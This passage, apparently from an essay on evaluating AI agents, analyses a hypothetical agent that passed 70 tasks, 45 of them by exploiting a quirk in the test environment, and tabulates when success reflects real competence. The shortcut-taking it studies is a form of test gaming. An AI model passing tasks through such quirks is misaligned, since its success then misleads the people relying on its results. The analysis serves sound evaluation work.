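Suppose we read the records of the agent that passed 70 tasks, and they suggest that it passed 45 by relying on the quirk and 25 without relying on it. We can then sort all 70 tasks by whether the agent relied on the quirk and by whether it still passes when the quirk is removed.

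| Route taken, according to the record | Passes without the quirk | Fails without the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Through the quirk | 17: the agent has the competence, but this success didn't manifest it | 28: the agent needed the quirk |
| Not through the quirk | 23: the success probably manifested competence | 2: the record has probably missed something |

If we only removed the quirk, we would credit the agent with all 40 successes in the first column, including 17 that it reached through the quirk. If we only read the records, we would discount 45 successes and miss that the agent could have managed 17 of them by itself. The 40 successes matter most to someone who wants to use the agent where there is no such quirk, while the 45 show how often it takes a shortcut when one is available.

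The two successes in the last cell need an explanation, since we have assumed that chance and a harder test aren't to blame. Perhaps the quirk helped without the agent doing anything to use it, as the wind and the tree help Robin after he has released his arrow. Some of the 23 could be lucky in the same way. A list of the gunman's own steps would include aiming and firing, as would a list for a marksman whose bullet hit. The record has to include what happened after the shot to tell the two killings apart.
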